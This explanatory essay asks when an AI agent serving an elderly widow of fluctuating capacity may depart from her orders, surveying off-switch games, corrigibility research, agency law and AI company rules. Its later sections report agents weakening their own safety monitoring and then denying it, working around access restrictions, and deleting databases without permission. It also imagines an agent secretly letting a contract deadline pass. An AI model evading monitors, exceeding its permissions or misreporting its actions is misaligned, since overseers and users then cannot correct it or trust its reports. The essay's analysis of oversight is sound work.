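In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The machine knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

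| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 she expects to lose 1 on average and refuses, and on version 2.0 she expects to gain 2 and agrees, so the average payoff is 1. The pair do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, she then knows the code is modern, and she agrees only if she has version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4.

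A machine may have reason to defer less when its user knows more. In a variant with three versions, a user who knows only the first digit of her version number does best if the machine always asks. If she knows the full number, the machine should run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The best policy for the pair therefore differs from the safest policy for the user, and a designer who wants to preserve the user's control may have to accept a lower payoff.

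The clearest practical result is that a machine can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed. This is a good argument for making an AI agent explain a suspicious payment to the widow before it considers blocking it. But Garber and colleagues assume that the human is rational, that asking has no drawbacks, and that there is only one decision. Explaining doesn't help with the decision about the house if the widow can repeat the moving date but can't use it to decide.

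*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking and derives a threshold for when a machine should ask. For example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. She values the move at +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent, so she expects a gain of 49 and would let the robot continue.

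The robot doesn't know whether this operator minds a toppled shelf enough to stop the move, and asking her carries a penalty of 100. If she treats a question as a warning, the robot should ask whenever the chance that she would want to stop exceeds 100/840, or about 12 percent. In the example the chance is 50 percent, so it should ask. But if she treats the question as routine, she will rely on her own estimate and approve. The robot can predict this, so asking isn't worth the penalty, and the load falls.

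A question is useful only if the person who receives it knows that it means something. If an AI agent asks the widow to approve every direct debit, its question about a transfer to a stranger will look like all the others. Tong finds that this problem can fade over repeated rounds, as the operator sees accidents or learns what a question means. A warehouse can perhaps tolerate accidents while its operator learns, but a widow who sells her house only once has no repeated rounds to learn from.

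### How later work has changed the original result

Research since 2025 has kept the idea that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer, but draws narrower conclusions from it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) rebuilds the game so that the machine learns the human's preferences from choices she reports. It confirms that, if she sometimes errs, a machine without uncertainty never defers. The paper also reports 1,000 simulations in which the machine received 30 imperfect comparisons between options. A method that produced only a single best estimate of her preferences never deferred. Three methods that also estimated their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and differed little from one another.

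Benavoli and colleagues also find that a machine defers less when communicating with the human carries a penalty. If every message carries one, a machine certain of the human's preferences will bypass her even if she never errs. A family that finds an AI agent's questions annoying and sets it to ask less is in effect raising that penalty.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) disputes the reasoning behind the original theorem. He gives two reasons why an uncertain machine might still not defer: it might not value learning, or it might not be certain that deferring would teach it what people prefer. The second reason is more relevant to fluctuating capacity, since an order the widow gives at six may not reveal what she wants.

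The machine may also have better sources than her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned in 2016 that a machine able to learn about a person's preferences elsewhere might disable the switch, gather the information, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists whether the machine has such sources among the conditions for deference. The warning is more pressing now because an AI agent with access to twenty years of the widow's emails and bank statements could treat today's order as one small piece of evidence. Her old messages may well be a better guide to her settled wishes than a confused instruction, but they can't show that she has changed her mind.

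Other researchers no longer make deference depend on uncertainty alone. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes a machine already trying to serve the human, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a method for making a machine accept correction, whatever its goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of built-in utilities is enough to ensure deference in an adapted version of Garber's game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps uncertainty for ordinary decisions but handles shutdown with a lexicographic ranking, in which no gain on a lower priority can make up for any loss on a higher one.

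Built-in deference answers much of Carey's objection, because it doesn't depend on the machine being uncertain of its own judgement. But the machine also obeys the toddler. That is tolerable for orders to stop, which somebody can usually reverse later. An order to send £5,000 to a stranger is harder to reverse, and a rule about shutdown doesn't cover it.

Two other papers approach the question from the human's side. *The Oversight Game* (2025) analyzes when to use limited human oversight, without assuming uncertainty about what the human wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyzes when a person should delegate to an AI system whose goals may differ from hers. It notes that a capable agent will face decisions she would never have reached alone. A principal choosing an agent has the same problem, since she can't test the agent on the decisions that will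 arise after she loses capacity.

None of this work establishes that trained AI systems behave like the machines in the games. *The Veto Variable* reports alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a system trained to defer may tend to correct its own lapses from deference, but finds no result that settles whether he is right.

### What the games leave out

A single error rate describes the widow poorly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI agent is right 80 percent of the time and that gains and losses are still 10. The agent should then defer to her if she errs less than 20 percent of the time, but she errs 5 percent of the time in the morning and 50 percent in the evening.

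| Policy, with half the decisions at each time of day | Average value |
|---|---|
| Always defer | 5.25 |
| Always act | 6 |
| Defer in the morning, act in the evening | 6.75 |
| Hold evening decisions until morning, then defer | 7.5, less the cost of waiting |

Her average error rate is 27.5 percent, so a machine that uses the average will never defer to her, even in the mornings, when she is much more reliable than it is. If waiting does little harm, the best policy is to wait for a better time to ask her, but the original game only lets the machine wait for an answer. The learning-to-defer rule can account for the time of day, since it compares human and machine on each case, but it needs a record of how accurate she was on similar cases, and nobody has one for selling her house.

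The model in which people err mostly on unimportant decisions fits her even worse. A machine using it would defer to her more about selling her house than about her weekly budget, although the sale is the decision she is least able to make.

The games also give no weight to the wrong of overruling someone. In the worked example, a machine that is 95 percent confident gets 9 from acting without the widow, whether or not she could have decided for herself. If bypassing her counted as a loss of 3 (an arbitrary figure, as is the zero that the games assume), acting would be worth 6, and the machine would defer as long as she erred less than 35 percent of the time, rather than less than 5 percent.

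A more basic problem is deciding what counts as an error. In the game, the human errs when she acts against her own preferences, which she knows and the machine has to guess. In practice, the machine would have to judge whether she had erred, and it could easily count her loan to her nephew as a mistake because she will probably lose the money. It would then be applying the outcome test of capacity. The games can't distinguish a woman who understands and accepts the risk from one who can't follow her bank statement, so a machine that uses their threshold needs another way to tell them apart.

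The models also include no outside assessor who could judge the widow's reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a second human only as a possible extension. The machine estimates the widow's error rate, compares it with its own, and acts on the result, much like a daughter named in the power of attorney as both agent and certifier. Unlike a dishonest daughter, it has nothing to gain from finding her unreliable. But if it overrates its own accuracy, it will also overrate her errors, and both mistakes lead it to act without her. An outside assessor would catch some of these cases if he examined her himself instead of relying on the machine's account of her refusals.

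## What threshold an AI agent should use

In the off-switch games, a machine that doubts an order can only act, wait or switch itself off. A real AI agent has more options, and they differ greatly in how much they would harm the principal if the agent has misjudged her.

Suppose the widow's AI agent can read her email, pay her bills and send documents she has signed. One morning she has it order a turkey for Christmas dinner at her house. At six that evening she tells it to send the buyers the signed contract for the house. Sending it will commit her to the sale and to moving out in November.

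### Five ways to stop obeying

| Response | What the agent does | What she loses if she has capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Reminds her that she will have to move out, and asks whether to send the contract | A minute |
| Decline | Tells her that it won't send the contract | The agent's help, though she can post it herself |
| Pause | Holds the contract until ten the next morning, and tells her so | A night, and perhaps the sale |
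| Alert someone | Tells her daughter about the order | Her privacy |
| Act on its own reading | Tells the buyers that the house is no longer for sale | The sale, and the decision itself |

The table lists the responses roughly from least to most serious, but circumstances can change the order. Declining is mild if the woman can walk to a postbox, but severe if she does everything through the agent. A pause has the same effect as a refusal if the buyers' offer expires at midnight. The agent can end a pause early, but it can't take back what it has told the daughter.

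In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) uses the term "activation problem" for how an always-present assistant decides whether to act, ask, monitor, wait, escalate or do nothing. Ferreira's example is an assistant that receives a critical warning from work, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The signals alone don't determine their order of importance. Ferreira also stresses that the assistant can only estimate its principal's condition, because it never observes it directly. The paper is theoretical and has no experimental results, so it provides a vocabulary for these choices but no tested threshold.

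### Software cannot hold the power

The widow can't solve the problem by naming the software as the agent in her power of attorney. Under the Uniform Law Commission's 2023 act on health-care decisions, an agent must be an "individual", meaning an adult or an emancipated minor. This also excludes companies, which are "persons" under the act but not individuals.

The rules for property are looser. The 2006 Uniform Power of Attorney Act lets a company serve as agent, and English law lets a trust corporation hold a power over property. Software is neither a person nor a company, but a company could hold the power and use software to do the work.

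The common law also treats agency as a relationship between persons, in which one agrees that the other will act on her behalf and under her control. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote this definition and argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents, because they are fundamentally software. If they are right, the widow's AI agent is legally more like a tool she uses than a person acting for her.

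Software, like a telephone, can't gain legal authority when its owner loses capacity. A certificate can give the daughter authority over the sale, and she can then tell the software what to send. But if the software overrules the widow by itself, nobody with legal authority has made the decision. Until legislators change this, an AI agent has authority to depart from the widow's orders only when it follows instructions that she gave earlier or that a human agent gives now.

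### Leaving every transfer to people

Under the most cautious rule, an AI agent may ask, warn or decline, but only people may decide that authority has passed from the principal. The leading AI companies' published rules for their models come close to this.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models. The models should now work out what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) rule out using that principle to overrule people for their own good. OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what somebody "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

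The model may still point out consequences a user has overlooked. It might suggest that she will regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". It must support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and it must not get around a prohibition. The widow's agent therefore couldn't pretend to obey her while asking the buyers' lawyer to delay the sale.

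Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, first published in January 2026, takes a similar position. Claude may refuse a task it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but may not deceive or sabotage the people it works for. Claude should generally respect a person's autonomy when a legal choice endangers only the person making it.

Scale is the best argument for leaving transfers to people. A daughter who overrates her judgment harms one mother, but an AI model may serve millions of people, so if it treats deafness or broken English as confusion, it can make the same error in thousands of homes at once. Few of the people affected could find out why, and a company would in effect have set a new standard of capacity that no legislature had considered.

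But the rule protects the widow poorly at six o'clock. OpenAI relies on the model to help her reflect, which she can't do at that hour. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples in the Spec because their answers are obvious, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A clear order from a confused principal is one such case. The agent may decline to send the contract, but if she depends on the agent for everything, repeated refusals have almost the same effect as taking the decision away from her.

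Both companies also admit that training doesn't reliably produce the behavior they describe. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

### Acting when the expected gain is large

Someone who cares mainly about results would object to an AI agent carrying out an order that it is nearly certain will ruin the widow. On this view, the agent should depart from an order once the loss it expects to prevent outweighs the wrong of overruling her. People already expect this of one another, so a neighbor who saw her handing her savings to a stranger at the door would step in without waiting for a certificate of incapacity.

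The argument is strongest when waiting does harm. Suppose the principal's home insurance lapses at midnight, and at 6 p.m. she forbids the agent to renew it because she thinks the insurer is a thief. Renewal costs £300, and she can cancel within two weeks and get most of the money back. If the agent obeys and the house burns down that night, she loses almost everything she owns. Disobeying her is therefore much easier to undo than obeying her.

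The contract is a different case, because the agent can prevent most of the loss by holding it overnight. The costs invented earlier for the house sale show how much depends on the agent's confidence:

| Chance that she lacks capacity | Expected loss if the agent takes over | Expected loss from a short delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 21 |
| 40% | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 25 = 13 |

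An agent that puts the chance that the principal lacks capacity at 80 percent will take over. If only 40 percent of the people it is this confident about actually lack capacity, it should have chosen the delay, and it can't detect the mistake from its own calculation. Defenders of this rule therefore need evidence that an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Nobody appears to have published such evidence for capacity to sell a house.

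### Waiting for a trigger she chose

The widow can settle much of this herself while she is well. She can tell the agent to follow her orders until a condition she has chosen arises and somebody other than the agent confirms it. For example, she might write:

- If I give an order about the house after four in the afternoon, hold it until I repeat it the next morning.
- If I can't explain the order on two mornings in a row, tell my sister.
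- If my doctor certifies in writing that I can't decide about the sale, follow my daughter's instructions about it.

Only the last instruction lets someone else decide for the widow. That person is her daughter, so the arrangement fits current law if the widow has also given her a suitable power of attorney. It also suits software, which can check the time of every order, a task a person might find tiring or embarrassing. Most importantly, the widow chose the arrangement, so the agent doesn't have to guess how much she would mind being overruled.

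Her instruction resembles what Ferreira calls a standing, revocable mandate, so at six she may simply tell the agent to ignore the hold. A user's later instruction usually replaces her earlier one, and the October Spec gives her more control over such matters than before. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can. She should therefore write that an evening cancellation also has to wait until morning. Having her lawyer keep the signed contract would be safer still, because the hold wouldn't depend on software she can override.

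Ferreira also distinguishes the right to direct an agent from the ability to keep it running or shut it down, an ability that the company selling the agent may hold. The widow might write her instructions in 2026 and need them in 2034, long after the company has retired the model. Its replacement could interpret them differently. While she is well, she or her daughter should test each new model with a sample evening order.

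The main weakness of this rule, as with every springing power, is that it can fail to trigger. If the widow never wrote any instructions, or her doctor won't sign, the agent goes on obeying her after she has lost capacity. Some missed triggers are the tradeoff for keeping the decision with people.

### Duties that fill the gaps

No set of instructions covers everything an AI agent will do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction does not specify which methods the agent may use, what it must report, or how often it should ask for consent. Kolt analyzes such problems using economic theory and the common law of agency, with attention to information that only the agent has, the agent's discretion, and its loyalty.

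Human agents have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for the principal. If similar duties applied to the widow's AI agent, it would need to ask where she will live before it sent the contract, and tell her if a similar house nearby had just sold for £40,000 more. It would also need to tell her if an estate agency supplied the software and earns a commission on the sale. It could do all of this without overruling her.

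The duty to reveal the commission is the most useful addition, because the other rules mostly concern the widow's mind and don't address who profits from her decision. Desai and Riedl find that current computer science leaves out loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include both when they train models to follow human values.

Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl reply that software can be easier to control than a person. An AI agent often reaches a bank or shop through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request services from another. The bank can design its API to refuse any transfer over £2,000, whatever the agent has concluded. This limit is a good safeguard against large unauthorized payments,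 but it can't detect whether a permitted payment is loyal to the widow.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI similarly distinguishes filling gaps from overriding orders, and asks for good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. But the widow's order may leave no gap. She has heard about the price, the commission and the need to move, and she still says "send it" while planning Christmas in the dining room. Fiduciary duties give the agent reasons to speak up and perhaps to decline, but they don't settle who should decide instead of her.

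### Confused and distressed users today

AI companies already have to decide what their systems should do when a user seems manic, confused or suicidal. The chatbot usually keeps talking to the user, and may gently question a delusion, suggest a break, or give a crisis line number.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In difficult test conversations about such symptoms, an updated GPT-5 gave the kind of answer the company wanted 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. Clinicians who rated the models' answers agreed with one another on what counted as a good answer only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

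Long conversations are harder for the models. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that indicated a risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86 percent of longer test conversations. Newer models have probably improved on both results. Neither company measured whether an agent with access to a bank account would carry out a confused user's order.

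In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who link their account to their teenager's. Parents can receive one if the system detects signs of acute distress and trained staff confirm them. The month before, OpenAI had said it was exploring letting users choose a contact whom ChatGPT could reach in a severe crisis. For the widow, the best contact would be somebody who gains nothing from the alert, like the trusted contact at a brokerage firm. If her daughter wanted control of the house, an alert every time the widow seemed confused would help the daughter build a case for it.

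False alarms limit what a company can do automatically. Suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, which matches OpenAI's estimate, and that a hypothetical detector finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. For every million users, it flags 630 people correctly and 9,993 wrongly, so about 94 percent of its alarms are false. That rate is acceptable if an alarm leads to a kind question, but not if it freezes an account or sends a message to the user's family. An alarm about the widow is more likely to be correct because her agent already knows about her turkey. But signs of mania or confusion still don't establish that she lacks capacity for a particular decision.

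### How well agents read their instructions

An agent that may depart from orders has to know what it has permission to do, and several incidents in 2026 give reason to doubt that AI agents know this. In October, OpenAI described agents that had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine coding work. One of them later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The reason for the behavior is still unknown, according to Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

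One of the agents was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) explains that the agent took this to include automated security messages. No automatic system stopped either of the two runs, and OpenAI has since revised one of its checks. An agent could easily misread an order from the widow in the same way. If she said "don't bother my daughter tonight", it might switch off the fraud alerts her bank sends to her daughter.

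Other agents have taken actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but developers reported that another model, GPT-5.6, had deleted files and whole databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports. Like the submitted form and the deleted files, the widow's signed contract can't be undone by an apology.

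Newer models seem better at staying within their instructions. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is progress, but a coding task usually has clearer limits than an order that a confused woman gives about her home.

For some long-running work, OpenAI also uses a monitor that follows the whole series of actions, can pause the session, and alerts the user, who may continue if the alarm was false. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI added the monitor after it had suspended access to a model over unwanted actions that its earlier tests had missed. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and those they missed were of low severity.

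That design protects a user from her agent, and it assumes that she can judge the alert. At six in the evening the widow would probably press "continue". A pause meant to protect her from her own confused order has to last until she is thinking more clearly, or somebody she has chosen has to review the order.

An agent can also depart from its instructions and then give a false account of what it did, as one of OpenAI's agents did when it denied weakening the monitoring. If the widow's agent disapproved of the sale, it might tell her it was dealing with the contract and then let the deadline pass. She would believe the agent had sent the contract, so she couldn't object or find another way to send it. Her daughter couldn't correct the agent either. An agent that quietly fails to help is therefore worse than one that openly declines, even if both are right about the house. Whatever threshold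 the agent uses, it should tell the widow each time it departs from an order and keep a record that her daughter or a court can read later.

### What the disagreement turns on

Whether an agent may act on its own judgment of capacity depends first on whether it can make that judgment from conversation. The widow's agent has some advantages over a doctor, because it hears from her morning and evening and can compare what she tells it with her bank statements and her Christmas order. But it may not know that she has an infection or a broken hearing aid, or that her nephew is typing on her account. Language models have matched specialists' judgments of capacity fairly well, but only when given the specialists' own findings. This evidence supports using an agent to notice that something is wrong and ask about it, but is too weak to justify letting the agent decide whether the principal has capacity.

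People also disagree about whether the agent may certify that the power has been triggered. The 2023 health-care act bars surrogates and their families from finding the patient incapable, because they gain authority from the finding. An AI agent can have a similar conflict of interest, even though software has no use for the widow's money. The company that runs it may earn more if it handles more of her affairs. Training can also reward an agent for finishing tasks, and a finding that she lacks capacity removes the person most likely to interrupt it. The agent should leave the decision to an independent certifier and hand over its evidence, including the conversations in which she seemed lucid.

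The rules differ least when somebody can undo the result. Even a cautious person might let the agent renew the insurance against the widow's orders, because she can cancel it the next day. A supporter of acting on expected gain should hesitate to let it reject the buyers, because she may be unable to undo that. A sensible threshold would therefore depend more on whether she can reverse the result than on whether the agent is obeying her.

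### The contract at six o'clock

| Rule | What the agent does with the contract | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only people transfer authority | Reminds her that she must move out and suggests waiting. If she insists, it sends the contract or openly declines | She binds herself to a sale she can't grasp |
| Act on expected gain | Keeps the contract and, if confident enough, rejects the offer | It ends a sale that she understood and wanted |
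| Wait for her chosen trigger | Holds the contract until ten under her own instruction, or follows her daughter if a doctor has certified incapacity for the sale | It sends the contract if she left no instruction and nobody has signed a certificate |
| Fill gaps with fiduciary duties | Tells her about the price and any commission, and asks where she will live. It then follows a clear answer or declines | She gives a clear answer that she can't use |

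Suppose she did write the instruction about evening orders. If she explains at ten the next morning that she is moving in with her sister and will cook the turkey there, the agent should send the contract at once, and the rule will have delayed it by sixteen hours. If she instead tells the agent to send the contract and asks which chairs to put in the dining room at Christmas, it should hold the order for another morning and then tell her sister. Even then, her daughter can't decide about the sale until someone independent has assessed her mother.

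If the widow left no instruction, the agent should first ask her where she will spend Christmas. If she names the house she is selling, the agent's best remaining option is to decline to send the contract until morning. The companies' rules allow this as long as the agent tells her openly and leaves her free to send the contract another way. The agent shouldn't tell her daughter without permission, because the daughter doesn't need to know before ten.

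This is harder if the offer expires at midnight, because a capable woman could lose her sale if the agent waits overnight. The agent could ask her whether it may request one more day from the buyers. She may well be able to decide this even at six o'clock, because she only has to understand that she would like more time.
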